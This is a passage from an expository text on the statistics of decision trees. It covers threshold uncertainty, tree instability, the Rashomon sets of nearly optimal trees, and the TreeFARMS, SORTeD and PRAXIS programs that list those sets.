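| 500 | 0.136 | 0.123 | 0.118 | 0.128 |
| 1,000 | 0.093 | 0.097 | 0.091 | 0.098 |
| 2,000 | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.074 |

With 200 cases, the confidence interval for the threshold covers between a sixth and a fifth of the feature's range. With 2,000 cases, it is still about half as long. Wald intervals are misleadingly short in small samples. At 75 cases, they contained the true threshold only 88% of the time, and 86% when the noise varied along the feature. RSS2 intervals were the most reliable, with coverage between 92% and 96% throughout.

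Real analyses would do worse than this. The Wald and RSS intervals used the true values of the slope, noise and density, which an analyst would have to estimate, and Banerjee and McKeague chose the subsample size through trial runs on data from the same known curve.

### Phosphorus in the Everglades

Fertiliser from farms had badly damaged large parts of the Everglades when, in 1994, the Florida legislature passed the Everglades Forever Act, which called for a limit on phosphorus that would prevent an imbalance in the wetland's plants and animals. Between 1992 and 1998, the Duke University Wetlands Center added phosphorus to channels at two unpolluted sites so that the concentration varied along them, and recorded how sensitive species responded. Qian, King and Richardson (2003) analysed the results partly by estimating thresholds, which they interpreted as the concentration at which imbalance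 begins, and measured the uncertainty with the ordinary bootstrap.

Banerjee and McKeague reanalysed data on one species, a bladderwort that ecologists consider important to the health of the whole system. They had 340 measurements of stem density from four dates between 1995 and 1998. Because water levels also affect the plant, analysing each date separately would have been better, but there was too little data, so they pooled the four dates.

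The best threshold was 12.8 parts per billion. The four 95% intervals were:

| Method | Interval (parts per billion) |
|---|---|
| Wald | 0.7 to 24.9 |
| RSS1 | 9.7 to 37.1 |
| Subsampling | 8.5 to 17.1 |
| RSS2 | 7.1 to 26.1 |

Florida was considering a limit of around 10 or 15 parts per billion, and the state's environmental agency recommended 10. Both limits lie inside all four intervals, so the bladderwort data cannot be used to choose between them. Banerjee and McKeague suggest using the lower end of an interval as a protective limit, but the lower end ranges from 0.7 to 9.7 depending on the method. They suspect that the Wald and RSS1 intervals are so wide because the estimate of b was small compared with the noise, which makes both methods unstable.

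There was also a dispute about whether 12.8 was a biological limit. Critics could argue that the number comes from an artificial model and is only crudely related to how the plants respond. Banerjee and McKeague accept that this is arguable but say regulators needed a number and had no better biological understanding to base it on.

The critics have the stronger case about what the 12.8 threshold means. The fitted curve showed a fairly steady decline in stem density, with no abrupt change near 12.8. By definition, the expected density at the best threshold has already fallen halfway from the average on the low-phosphorus side to the average on the high side, so the harm starts at a lower concentration. The threshold also depends on the doses in the experiment. More measurements at high concentrations could have raised it even if the plant's response stayed the same, just as recruiting older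 people raised the age threshold from 50 to 60.

### When the outcome really does jump

The error in locating a threshold shrinks much faster with sample size if the outcome changes abruptly there. As the previous section showed, shifting the threshold by δ then increases the error rate in proportion to δ instead of δ², so the number of extra errors in a sample of n is proportional to nδ. Setting this equal to the noise, which is about √(nδ), gives a location error of about 1/n, so doubling the sample halves it. Ignoring constants, a sample of 1,000 locates a jump to within about 0.001 of the feature's range, compared with about 0.1 for the best threshold on a smooth curve.

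Change-point analysis assumes such a jump. If the real curve is smooth, its intervals are far too narrow, because they are based on the fast rate when the slow one applies. Banerjee and McKeague therefore preferred their own method for the Everglades, where nobody could assume in advance that there was a jump.

### Populations with two best thresholds

The cube-root law assumes that the population has a single best threshold. That can be false. Take f(x) = x², with the feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The curve is U-shaped, and thresholds of −0.71 and 0.71 (that is, ±1/√2) are exactly equally good. A formula from Klusowski (2020), in *Analyzing CART*, shows where they come from. For an evenly spread feature, the best threshold is

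midpoint ± half the range × √(v/(v + ρ²)),

where v measures how far the curve at the threshold lies from the overall average, and ρ is the correlation between the one-split tree's predictions and the outcome. In this example v and ρ² are equal, so the formula gives 0 ± √(1/2).

Each sample will favour a threshold of 0.71 or −0.71 by chance, and more data will not settle the choice. For a case at 0.9, where the true average is 0.81, a tree split at 0.71 predicts 0.74, while a tree split at −0.71 predicts 0.26 because it puts the case in a large group. A second split makes the two trees' predictions similar in most places. The tree that starts at 0.71 would next split at −0.65, and the tree that starts at −0.71 would next split at 0.65.

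Banerjee and McKeague conclude that analysts should use a single threshold only when they have reason to expect an upward or downward trend. Such a trend usually gives one best threshold, but guaranteeing this requires a further condition. With several features, Bühlmann and Yu also have to assume that one feature is strictly the best to split on.

### Splits near the edge of the data

The law also fails if the feature is unrelated to the outcome. The curve is then flat, so every threshold is equally useless in the population, and only noise makes one look better than another in the sample. The chosen thresholds crowd towards the ends of the range instead of scattering evenly. Morgan and Messenger noticed this in 1973, and Breiman and his co-authors later named it end-cut preference.

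Splits on pure noise tend to fall near the ends of a variable's range because noise has more chances to produce a high score there. A split scores well if the two sides have different averages. Moving a threshold from the 500th case to the 510th hardly changes either average, so the two splits have nearly the same score. Moving it from the first case to the second can change the left-hand average a lot, because the added case makes up half of it. In a large sample, how closely two scores are related depends on the ratio between the group sizes, so the scores for groups of 4 and 8 are about as closely related as those for groups of 40 and 80. Each doubling of the smaller group therefore gives noise roughly one new chance to produce a high score. In a sample of 10,000, there are about as many doublings between 1 case and 100 as between 100 and 5,000, so roughly half of pure-noise splits should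 leave fewer than 1% of the cases on one side.

Xu, Cai and Tan (2026) give the current form of the result in *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART*. In large samples, the chance that the smaller side has between n^a and n^b cases is at least (b − a)/e, for any a < b between 0 and 1 (e is about 2.72). Taking a close to 0 and b = 1/2 gives a chance of at least 18% that the smaller side has fewer than √n cases, which is under 1,000 in a sample of a million. They prove that this also holds when the curve is not flat, if its variation within the group is small enough to be lost in the noise. This is common deep in a tree, where earlier splits have already captured most of the pattern.

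Such splits do most harm when people use a tree to estimate something about individuals. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) had already questioned this use of decision trees. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) studied trees that estimate how much a treatment helps different kinds of people. Even in the easiest case, a randomised experiment in which the effect is the same for everyone, the worst error anywhere in the range can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size n, because the tree creates groups of only a handful of people and estimates the effect separately in each.

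In a simulation of 1,000 cases with two features and a true effect of zero, the estimates were most accurate in the middle of the range, got worse towards the edges, and got worse everywhere as the trees grew deeper. Few cases fall into a tree's tiny groups, so the average error can be small even when the estimates for some people are very poor. Using one part of the data to build the tree and another to estimate the effects hardly helps, because a group that is tiny in one part is usually tiny in the other.

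A split near the edge can also reflect a real pattern in the data. Xu and colleagues give the example of a curve that is flat up to 0.5 and then rises in a straight line. Once the tree has split off most of the rising part, the remaining group may run from 0 to just above 0.5, and the best split cuts off only the small piece at the end where the outcome still changes. An analyst cannot tell this useful split from an accidental one by the threshold's position alone.

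## How small changes in the data change the whole tree

So far only the thresholds have moved, while the features and their order stayed the same. A small change in the data can also replace the question at the top of a tree, and then the questions below it change too. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) called a learning method unstable if small changes in its training data can cause large changes in the model it builds. He listed decision trees as unstable, along with neural networks and linear regression on a selected subset of variables. He classed nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar training cases, as stable.

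### How one case can change the top question

Suppose a dataset has 20 cases, 10 positive and 10 negative, and two yes/no features, A and B.

| | B: yes | B: no |
|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 5 positive, 2 negative | 3 positive |
| A: no | 2 positive | 8 negative |

A greedy method chooses which feature to split on first. Suppose one of the three positive cases with A but not B was mislabeled and is really negative. The table shows both features before and after the correction.

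| | Cases with the feature | Cases without it | Impurity after the split | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 8 positive, 2 negative | 2 positive, 8 negative | 0.320 | 4 |
| B, before | 7 positive, 2 negative | 3 positive, 8 negative | 0.374 | 5 |
| A, after | 7 positive, 3 negative | 2 positive, 8 negative | 0.370 | 5 |
| B, after | 7 positive, 2 negative | 2 positive, 9 negative | 0.319 | 4 |

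After the correction, the tree splits first on B instead of A. The correction changes the difference in errors between the two splits by two, because it adds an error to A's split and removes one from B's.

In *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning*, Dwyer (2007) explains that instability in trees generally arises when the two best splits have such close scores that a small change in the data reverses their order. Dwyer credits Li and Belford (2002), in *Instability of decision tree classification algorithms*, with theorems on how much the data must change before the best split at a given node changes.

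A single case matters less in a larger sample. With 200 cases in the same proportions, it would take six such corrections to put B ahead. But a new sample differs from the old one in far more than a few cases. If the table describes the whole population, A alone is right for 15% of cases and B alone for 10%. B would then make fewer errors than A in about a quarter of samples of 20 cases, and in about 7% of samples of 200. Lower splits are more likely to change than the top one because they are based on fewer cases.

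### What happens below the top split

The ten loans show how a new top split affects the rest of the tree. Suppose the bank adds an eleventh borrower, who had an income of 50 and debt payments of 60% and defaulted. The best income threshold now leaves an impurity of 0.341, and a debt threshold of 43.5% leaves 0.273. The top question is therefore about debt, and the greedy method grows this tree:

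- Are debt payments at most 43.5%?
  - No: predict "defaults".
  - Yes: is income at most 23.5?
    - Yes: predict "defaults".
    - No: predict "repays".

The old tree split on income at 41.5 and then on debt at 25%. Both trees have three leaves and classify the original ten borrowers without error, so they have the same penalised error on those ten.

Both thresholds have moved a lot, although the new borrower is not close to 25% debt or an income of 23.5. The threshold of 25% was the best way to divide the six borrowers with incomes of at most 41.5. The new tree never forms that group, and its second question instead divides the eight borrowers with debt payments of at most 43.5%. The eleventh borrower's default changes the prediction for an applicant with an income of 30 and debt payments of 30% from "defaults" to "repays", although the two have little in common.

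### Unstable predictions and unstable structure

Changing a tree's structure does not always change its predictions. If the trees for the 20 cases stop after one split, the A tree and the B tree disagree on five cases. If they may split again, the tree that starts with A predicts "positive" for everyone with A and splits the rest on B. The tree that starts with B does the same with the features swapped. Both trees then predict "positive" for anyone with at least one of the two features, so the correction changes the first split but none of the predictions.

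Researchers therefore measure the stability of a tree's structure separately from the stability of its predictions. Turney's 1995 technical note, *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, defined a method's stability by its predictions. The analyst trains the method on two samples from the same source and calculates how often the two models give a new case the same class. Turney had used decision trees to help engineers find the causes of low yield in a factory. The engineers had good reason to think the causes were fairly constant, and they lost confidence when each batch of data produced a radically different tree, even though the trees predicted well.

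Turney recommended comparing the models on artificial cases, with each feature drawn independently, instead of on real ones. If two features are strongly correlated, a tree grown on one sample may use the first and a tree grown on another sample may use the second. The two trees will agree on nearly all real cases, because the features nearly always agree, and will differ only on cases that break the correlation. Agreement on artificial cases therefore measures how similar the trees are as rules. For a lender who wants to know how many applicants would get a different answer, agreement on real cases is the relevant figure.

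High stability alone does not make a method good, as Turney also pointed out, because a method that ignores the data and always returns the same model is perfectly stable.

Dwyer and Holte's *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning* (2007) proposed region stability as a way to compare the structure of two trees. It is the probability that both trees send a random case to equivalent leaves, meaning leaves with the same prediction and the same set of tests on the way down, in any order. The measure can treat two thresholds as equal if they differ by no more than a set percentage of the feature's range.

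Dwyer grew one tree on each half of a dataset about types of glass. The first four questions in both trees used the same features in the same order, and their thresholds differed on average by less than 3% of the feature's range. Yet with no allowance for differences in thresholds, the region stability of the two trees was zero. A structural comparison that requires identical thresholds cannot distinguish small threshold shifts from real changes in the questions.

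### Experiments with greedy trees

Dwyer and Holte's best-known example uses a medical dataset with 142 cases and 18 features, where the task is to tell malignant lymphoma from metastases. They grew a tree with C4.5 on 106 randomly chosen cases, then added one more random case and grew the tree again.

| | 106 cases | 107 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Splits | 5 | 9 |
| Leaves | 8 | 13 |
| Features used | 4 | 8 |
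| Top question | number of affected nodes | type of change in the node |

Only one path from top to leaf was the same in both trees. Dwyer then checked whether the added case was unusual by adding each of the other unused cases separately to the original 106. About three quarters of the resulting trees (27) differed from the original, and there were six distinct trees altogether. If a doctor had seen only one of them, adding a different case could have overturned their conclusions about which symptoms matter. *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning* makes the same point about data mining, where a change in the tree also changes the knowledge that people extract from it. That knowledge may be only a "noisy artifact".

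Dwyer and Holte chose the lymphoma example, a single small dataset, as an illustration. Their main experiment used 16 datasets of at least 500 cases each to study active learning, in which a program chooses the cases that people should label next. They ran each of five selection methods 25 times per dataset from different starting samples, and measured how similar the resulting C4.5 trees were across runs.

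Choosing cases at random gave some of the least similar trees. With C4.5's usual splitting score and no allowance for differences in thresholds, its average rank for similarity was 4.5 out of 5. Using a single tree to choose the cases it classified with the least confidence was hardly better, at 4.1. Dwyer and Holte attribute this to the instability of that tree, which leads different runs to select different cases. Using a committee of ten trees to choose the cases on which their predictions differed most gave an average rank of 1.8 and more accurate trees.

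Breiman's experiments show how much instability costs in accuracy. For numerical outcomes there is an exact relation:

average squared error of single trees = squared error of their average + variance of their predictions.

The trees here come from many independent training sets. Breiman had only one per problem, so he imitated the others with bootstrap samples, a procedure called *bagging*. On five datasets with numerical outcomes, averaging 25 trees cut the squared error by 21% to 46%, a rough estimate of how much of a single tree's error came from chance variation in the training sample. On eleven classification datasets, a vote among 50 trees cut the error rate by 6% to 77%. The smallest gain was on diabetes data, where the error rate fell from 25.3% to 23.9%. Breiman suspected that bagging was already close to the lowest achievable error on that dataset.

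### What optimal trees change

Decision trees can be unstable even when they are not built greedily. In the example with 20 cases, the feature with the fewest errors also changed from A to B, so an exact search for the best tree with one split would have switched as well. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) say that trees are unstable because many different models have similar predictive power. A slight change in the data can then change which one ranks first. They report that optimal trees are more stable than greedy ones but still unstable, and they define a distance between trees to help choose more stable ones.

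Optimal trees have a guarantee that greedy trees lack. Relabelling one case changes the error count of any fixed tree by at most one. If a different tree becomes optimal after the change, its structure may be completely different, but its penalised error on the original labels was at most two misclassified cases above the minimum.

With a greedy method, a small change in the data can also greatly change the tree's accuracy. For the borrowers who default when they have exactly one of two traits, C4.5 returned a single leaf that was wrong half the time. Adding one borrower makes the data slightly unbalanced, which gives a split on one trait a tiny gain. The method can then split on that trait and then on the other, producing a tree with no errors.

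In *Optimal Survival Trees*, Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2020) compared their own method for building survival trees, which predict the time until an event such as death, with two greedy methods from the R packages rpart and ctree. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each from a known tree. Their method repeatedly improves randomly generated trees one split at a time, aiming for the optimal tree without proving that it has found it.

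In one test, each of three methods was trained on two separate samples of the same size. Stability was measured by how far cases that shared a leaf in one tree also shared a leaf in the other. With more than 1,000 training cases, all three methods became more stable as the samples grew, and the optimised trees were the most similar to each other.

In small samples the greedy method ctree was the most stable, because it grew the smallest trees. At 100 cases, 33% of its trees had fewer than two splits, compared with 27% of the optimised trees. Trees from 100 or 200 cases resembled each other more than trees from 500 cases did, but they were less accurate, because many of them missed most of the pattern.

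In another test, Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues added random noise of up to 5% or 10% of each feature's range to the numerical features in the training data. All three methods lost similar amounts of accuracy, and the optimised trees remained the most accurate. There was no sign that searching over many more trees had made the optimised method more sensitive to chance variation in the data.

These simulations favour stability in one respect, because each dataset came from a decision tree and so had one correct structure that every method could converge on with enough data. There may be no such structure when the outcome changes smoothly or when several features carry the same information.

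### How much of the variation comes from the structure

A tree's predictions can vary between samples because the share of positive cases in a leaf varies even if the leaf's boundaries stay fixed, and because the boundaries can also move. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (Cavus, 2026) tries to measure these two effects separately, using data on bank marketing, home-equity loans and credit card default in Taiwan.

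Cavus treats the outcomes in a dataset as partly luck. A borrower with a 30% risk of default either defaults or doesn't, and the records could easily have come out differently. To simulate this, Cavus estimated each person's probability of the outcome with a logistic regression, drew 200 alternative sets of outcomes from those probabilities, and grew a tree on each set.

Cavus calls the variance inside a fixed leaf *leaf regret*. For a leaf with n cases and a true proportion p of positives, it is p(1 − p)/n. *Structural regret* is the variance of a given person's prediction across refitted trees, and Cavus describes how to estimate it by growing trees on bootstrap samples. Cavus claims that the total variance is the sum of average leaf regret and structural regret.

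These definitions appear to count the leaf noise twice. Refitted trees differ in their leaf shares as well as in their boundaries, so the variance across them is already the total. Suppose the boundaries never moved at all. Predictions would still vary from tree to tree because of leaf noise, so structural regret would equal leaf regret, and their sum would be twice the true variance. The law of total variance gives the correct split. If S is the structure and p̂ is the predicted probability for one person, then

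Var(p̂) = E[Var(p̂ | S)] + Var(E[p̂ | S]).

The first term is the average noise within a fixed structure. The second is the variance, across structures, of each structure's average prediction. Cavus's structural regret corresponds to the left-hand side, so subtracting the leaf regret from it gives the part due to structure.

| | Leaf regret | Variance across trees | Ratio reported by Cavus | Ratio after subtracting leaf regret |
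|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 0.000096 | 0.001473 | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.001511 | 0.010521 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Bank marketing | 0.000120 | 0.001520 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

The correction lowers each ratio by exactly one, so Cavus's main finding still holds, and between 86% and 93% of the variance comes from changes in the boundaries. Counting the leaf noise twice would also explain why the error was easy to miss, since it would raise the sum of the two terms by only 7% to 14%. Cavus reports that this sum matched the simulated variance almost perfectly. A person's predicted probability typically varied by about 4 percentage points on two of the datasets and by 10 on home-equity loans.

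The ratios may still be too high, because the analyst must estimate p from the leaf itself and a greedy method picks leaves that look pure in its sample. A leaf with three positive cases out of three gets an estimated leaf regret of zero, although its true share of positive cases could easily be 80%. The ratios also don't distinguish a small shift in a threshold from a new question at the top of the tree, since both count as changes in structure.

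Cavus also tested whether lenders could use the variance to decide when to withhold a prediction. Cavus ranked people by regret, removed the least stable ones step by step, and tracked recall, the share of actual positive cases that the tree identified. Recall rose from 92% to 100% on German credit data, but fell sharply towards zero on several of the six datasets in this test.

Cavus interprets the collapse as an honest result, because it reveals that the positive predictions rested on noise. A simpler explanation is that when positive cases are rare, the most stable predictions are confident negatives, for which p(1 − p) is close to zero. Removing unstable cases then removes most of the people the tree would have classified as positive, and the tree misses the positive cases that remain. A lender who used this rule to screen for defaults could be left with a stable group of applicants and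 no warning about the defaulters among them.

### Whether larger trees are more stable

Most statisticians expect larger trees to be less stable, and the band of unstable cases that Bühlmann and Yu described around every threshold supports this view. Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev (2019) conclude in *Stability of Decision Trees and Logistic Regression* that larger trees are more stable. They define stability by how much the expected error on a new case changes when one training case is removed, and they claim that this change is at most 1/v for a tree with v leaves. The bound would be 1/2 for a tree with two leaves and 1/100 for a tree with 100 leaves.

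One argument is that a removed case can affect predictions only in its own leaf, and that a new case lands in that leaf with probability 1/v. This holds only if the rest of the tree stays the same, but when Dwyer and Holte changed their data by one case, nearly every path in the tree changed.

The probability of 1/v, where v is the number of leaves, is also too low unless all leaves are the same size, because a randomly chosen training case is more likely to come from a large leaf. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of cases in each leaf, the chance that a new case lands in the same leaf as the removed one is the sum of their squares. This sum is 1/v when the leaves are equal and higher otherwise. In a tree with ten leaves, one of which holds 90% of the cases, the sum is at least 81%, while 1/v is 10%.

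The experiment in the paper does not settle the matter. Arsov and colleagues used only 20 training cases, reasoning that removing one case from a large sample has almost no effect. They list results for trees with 8, 16, 64, 128 and 256 leaves, but a tree cannot have more leaves than training cases, so the numbers above 20 must have been limits that the trees never reached. As the listed number of leaves rose, the average change in error on the whole training set fell from 0.048 to 0.026. The change in error on the removed case fell from 0.90 to 0.55, but at every listed size it was far above 1/v, the bound that Arsov and colleagues also claim for it.

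Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, since removing one training case has a different effect from drawing a whole new sample. Suppose a tree has n training cases and v equal leaves with fixed boundaries. Removing one case changes the class shares in its leaf by an amount proportional to v/n, but only 1/v of new cases fall in that leaf. The average change is therefore proportional to 1/n, however many leaves there are. Drawing a new sample changes every leaf, and the variance of a class's share in each is p(1 − p)v/n, where p is the expected share. This variance grows with the number of leaves. With 1,000 cases and two evenly mixed classes, the standard deviation of a leaf's share is about 3 percentage points for a tree with 4 leaves and 16 points for one with 100. Moving boundaries add to this variation.

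Size alone does not determine stability, though. In Dwyer and Holte's experiment, trees built from committee-chosen cases had 38% more leaves on average than those built from randomly chosen cases, yet varied less from run to run. Better-chosen data can outweigh the effect of extra splits. Breiman found a similar exception in linear regression, where selecting only a few variables is unstable but using all of them is fairly stable, because it avoids close choices about which ones to include.

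## The set of nearly optimal trees

The six trees that Dwyer and Holte got from their lymphoma data each came from a slightly different set of cases. But even on one fixed dataset, many trees usually fit about equally well, and a program that returns a single tree doesn't show the others. Since 2022, programs have been able to list all the nearly optimal trees, at least for small trees.

### Where the name comes from

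Breiman named the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four characters give incompatible accounts of a samurai's death. The effect occurs when several models predict equally well but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter.

Breiman's main example was linear regression. An analyst who wants the best equation with five out of 30 variables has about 140,000 to choose from, and Breiman wrote that there are usually many that fit within 1% of the best. He also found that removing a random 2% or 3% of the training data could give him a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, each time from new random starting values, he found 32 different solutions with about equal test error.

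These examples show that good alternatives exist, but not how many. Counting them requires an exact definition of "about equally well".

### The definition, with an example

The usual definition for trees starts from the penalised error, the share of cases misclassified plus a charge λ for each leaf. The analyst chooses a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set then contains every tree t for which

penalised error of t ≤ (1 + ε) × penalised error of the best tree.

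Suppose there are 100 cases, the penalty is 0.01 per leaf, and the best tree has three leaves and 20 errors. Its penalised error is 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23. With a tolerance of 5%, the limit on penalised error is 1.05 × 0.23 = 0.2415.

| Leaves | Errors | Penalised error | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.23 | yes (the best tree) |
| 2 | 22 | 0.24 | yes |
| 4 | 20 | 0.24 | yes |
| 3 | 22 | 0.25 | no |

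A leaf counts the same as one error here, so the set consists of all trees whose errors and leaves add up to 24 or less. The total is always a whole number, so any tolerance between about 4.4% and 8.6% gives the same set. At 4%, the set contains only the trees that tie for best.

With λ = 0.05 and all nine thresholds allowed for each feature, the Rashomon set for the ten loans contains eight trees even at a tolerance of zero. Each has three leaves and makes no errors, which gives it the lowest possible penalised error, 0.15. Four split first on income, at 23.5, 41.5 or 48.5, and four split first on debt payments, at 17.5%, 27.5% or 43.5%. Half of the eight use the same splits as the other half in the opposite order. The next-best score is 0.20, so the set contains only these eight trees at any tolerance below 33%.

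A Rashomon set contains trees that are good enough by the tolerance the analyst chooses. Whether they are also statistically indistinguishable depends on the sample size. In the example with 100 cases, two trees that disagree on ten cases would typically differ by about three errors by chance, so a gap of one error is no evidence that one tree is better. With 100,000 cases, the same 5% tolerance allows 1,150 extra errors. Two trees that disagree on a tenth of those cases would typically differ by only about 100 errors by chance, so many members of the set would be demonstrably worse than the best tree.

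### How TreeFARMS lists every member

There are far too many possible trees to check one by one. TreeFARMS, the program that Xin and colleagues published in 2022, was the first to list the complete Rashomon set of small trees on real datasets. It accepts only yes/no features, so users must binarise numerical features first.

TreeFARMS first runs GOSDT, the program from *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, to find the lowest possible penalised error, and multiplies this by 1 + ε to set the limit for near-optimal trees. It then searches again, discarding a half-built tree only if no completed version could be within the limit, whereas a search for the optimal tree discards it if no completed version could beat the best tree so far. TreeFARMS also switches off two of GOSDT's shortcuts, which never remove the best tree but could remove near-optimal ones.

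With the same 100 cases and a limit of 0.2415, the search might reach a half-built tree with four leaves. Two are final and two may still split. If the final leaves misclassify 21 cases, the penalised error will be at least 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, even if every other prediction is correct. This is above the limit, so TreeFARMS discards the tree and every tree that could grow from it.

If the final leaves misclassify only 20 cases, the bound is 0.24 and the search keeps the half-built tree. Two further checks can rule out trees that grow from it. If the open leaves contain two cases with identical features and different outcomes, any tree must misclassify one of them, which raises the bound to 0.25. Another split would add at least 0.01 for the extra leaf, so no larger version can meet the limit and only the four-leaf tree itself remains a candidate.

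TreeFARMS avoids repeating work by finding the acceptable subtrees for each group of cases once and reusing them wherever the group appears. For example, the borrowers with incomes of at most 41.5 and debt payments above 25% form the same group whether the tree splits first on income or on debt payments. For each way of splitting a group, TreeFARMS finds the acceptable subtrees on the left and on the right, pairs them up, and keeps the pairs whose combined score is within the limit.

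The number of pairs can still be enormous. But the error share can take only about as many values as there are training cases, so many subtrees have the same score. TreeFARMS stores subtrees as a single entry when they cover the same group of cases and have the same score. Xin and colleagues illustrate this with ten cases, a score limit of 0.40, and a top split that sends five cases each way. The left half has one subtree with a score of 0.30, two with 0.20 and two with 0.10. The right half has one with 0.20 and two with 0.10. These subtrees combine into 15 trees, but TreeFARMS adds up only six pairs of scores. One pair, 0.30 + 0.20, exceeds the limit, and the other five cover the remaining 14 trees. The stored entries also let an analyst draw trees at random from a set too large to write out.

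### What the first full counts showed

The size of each set is the running time that Xin and colleagues report multiplied by the number of trees found per second. The penalty per leaf was 0.01, and the tolerance was 15% for the voting records and 10% for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Cases | Yes/no features | Running time | Trees in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupons for expensive restaurants | 1,417 | 15 | 5 minutes | 440 million |
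| Monk2 (artificial) | 169 | 11 | 46 seconds | 106 million |
| Coupons for bars | 1,913 | 15 | 4 minutes | 5.1 million |
| COMPAS (re-arrest within two years) | 6,907 | 12 | 3 seconds | 265,000 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 10,459 | 17 | 64 minutes | 81,000 |
| Votes in the US Congress | 435 | 32 | 17 seconds | 1 |

The number of nearly optimal trees is hard to predict from the size of the dataset. The smallest dataset has the second-largest set, and the voting records have only one nearly optimal tree. The set is likely to be small when the best tree makes few errors, because the tolerance is a percentage of that tree's penalised error. If the best tree had two leaves and misclassified 4% of the 435 voting records, its penalised error would be 0.06, and a tolerance of 15% would allow only 0.009 more, which is less than the penalty for one extra leaf.

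Before TreeFARMS, the natural way to look for alternative trees was to fit trees to many resamples of the data or draw them from a probability distribution over trees. Xin and colleagues gave four such methods about the same running time as TreeFARMS, and they found very few of the nearly optimal trees. On Monk2, a Bayesian sampling method found 488 distinct trees and the others found up to about 20,000, but nearly all of these were not close enough to optimal to belong to the set. The best method found about 14 of the set's 106 million trees. On COMPAS, the best method was a random forest, which found about 200 of 265,000.

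Some trees in the set differ substantially from one another. For Monk2, Xin and colleagues mapped the set (with a penalty of 0.025 per leaf and a tolerance of 20%) so that similar trees lay close together. The ten best trees lay in different parts of the map. Different features appeared at the top, even within clusters of otherwise similar trees. Xin and colleagues had expected much of the set to share a top split, because people usually assume that this split holds most of the information.

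### Removing cases

The Rashomon set also puts a limit on how far an optimal tree can move when the data change. Xin and colleagues proved that if an analyst removes K of the n cases, the best tree for the remaining cases is already in the Rashomon set of the full data, provided that

ε ≥ 2K / (n × lowest penalised error on the full data).

With 1,000 cases, ten removed and a lowest penalised error of 0.25, the required tolerance is 20/250, or 8%.

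The proof compares the best tree on the full data (the old tree) with the best tree after K of the n cases are removed (the new tree). Removing K cases changes the error share of any fixed tree by at most K/n. The old tree's error share therefore rises by at most K/n on the reduced data, where the new tree does at least as well. Restoring the cases raises the new tree's error share by at most another K/n, so on the full data it is at most 2K/n above the minimum.

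The factor of two is unnecessary if the analyst fixes the leaf charge as a number of errors instead of a share of the data. Removing K cases then lowers every tree's total by between 0 and K, so the new best tree was at most K errors behind the original best tree before the removal. In the example, a tolerance of 4% is enough.

Instability and the Rashomon effect are therefore closely connected. The analyst can compute, once, a single set containing every tree that an optimal method could return after any ten of 1,000 cases are removed. Refitting after each removal would be impossible, because there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose the ten cases. A second theorem extends this to near-optimal trees. In the same example, every tree within 5% of the best on the reduced data is within 13.2% of the best on the full data.

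The guarantee covers only optimal trees, so the trees that C4.5 grew for Dwyer and Holte could lie outside the set. It also weakens quickly as the change in the data grows, because it needs a larger tolerance. In a sample of 107 cases with a lowest penalised error of 0.2, removing one case requires a tolerance of 9%. Removing a quarter of the cases, with a lowest penalised error of 0.25, requires 200%. The converse of the guarantee does not hold, because a tree can belong to the set without being the best tree for any reduced version of the data.

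Xin and colleagues removed 1% of the cases from the data about coupons for expensive restaurants. In one test, all the removed cases were people who often went to such restaurants, and in another they were people above a certain income. The best tree could change, but trees that scored well on the full data nearly always scored well on the reduced data too.

### Faster methods: SORTeD and PRAXIS

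TreeFARMS requires the analyst to choose a tolerance in advance. If it is too high, the program may run out of time or memory, and the trees found by then may not include the best ones. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, solved this by producing the trees in order from best to worst, so an analyst can stop at any point without missing a tree better than those already found.

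To produce trees from lowest score to highest, SORTeD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each group of cases. Suppose a split has left-hand subtrees with scores of 0.10 and 0.40, and right-hand subtrees with scores of 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination scores 0.20. The next-best combination replaces one subtree with its runner-up. Replacing the right-hand subtree gives 0.42 and replacing the left-hand one gives 0.50, so SORTeD returns the tree with 0.42 next and keeps the other in a queue. It computes further subtrees only when they are needed.

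SORTeD also has a shortcut for the bottom two levels of a tree. It counts how many cases of each outcome have each feature and each pair of features, then finds the remaining counts by subtraction. For example, the number of cases with A but not B is the number with A minus the number with both. From these counts, SORTeD can calculate the errors of every tree of depth two without sorting the data further. Arslan and colleagues report that it runs up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS.

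Both programs can still take exponential time for each tree they output. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, accept missing a small fraction of the nearly optimal trees in exchange for speed. For every possible split, PRAXIS quickly builds a good, though not necessarily optimal, subtree on each side. If the combined score of these subtrees exceeds the limit, it drops the split.

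Suppose the limit on errors plus leaf penalties is 75, and the quickly built left and right subtrees for a split score 30 and 40. Their total of 70 is within the limit, so PRAXIS keeps the split. It then looks for all left subtrees that score at most 75 − 40 = 35. If the best of them scores 27, the limit for right subtrees rises to 75 − 27 = 48. Finding a right subtree that scores below 40 would raise the limit on the left. PRAXIS alternates between the two sides until neither limit rises.

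PRAXIS misses a tree when it discards one of the tree's splits because the quick subtrees below that split score too badly. If the quick subtrees for another split score 30 and 50, the total is 80 and PRAXIS discards the split, even if the best possible subtrees would have totalled 72. Heile and colleagues report that PRAXIS still recovers almost the whole set. With their default way of building quick subtrees, the time per tree grows in proportion to the number of cases, the cube of the number of features and the cube of the depth.

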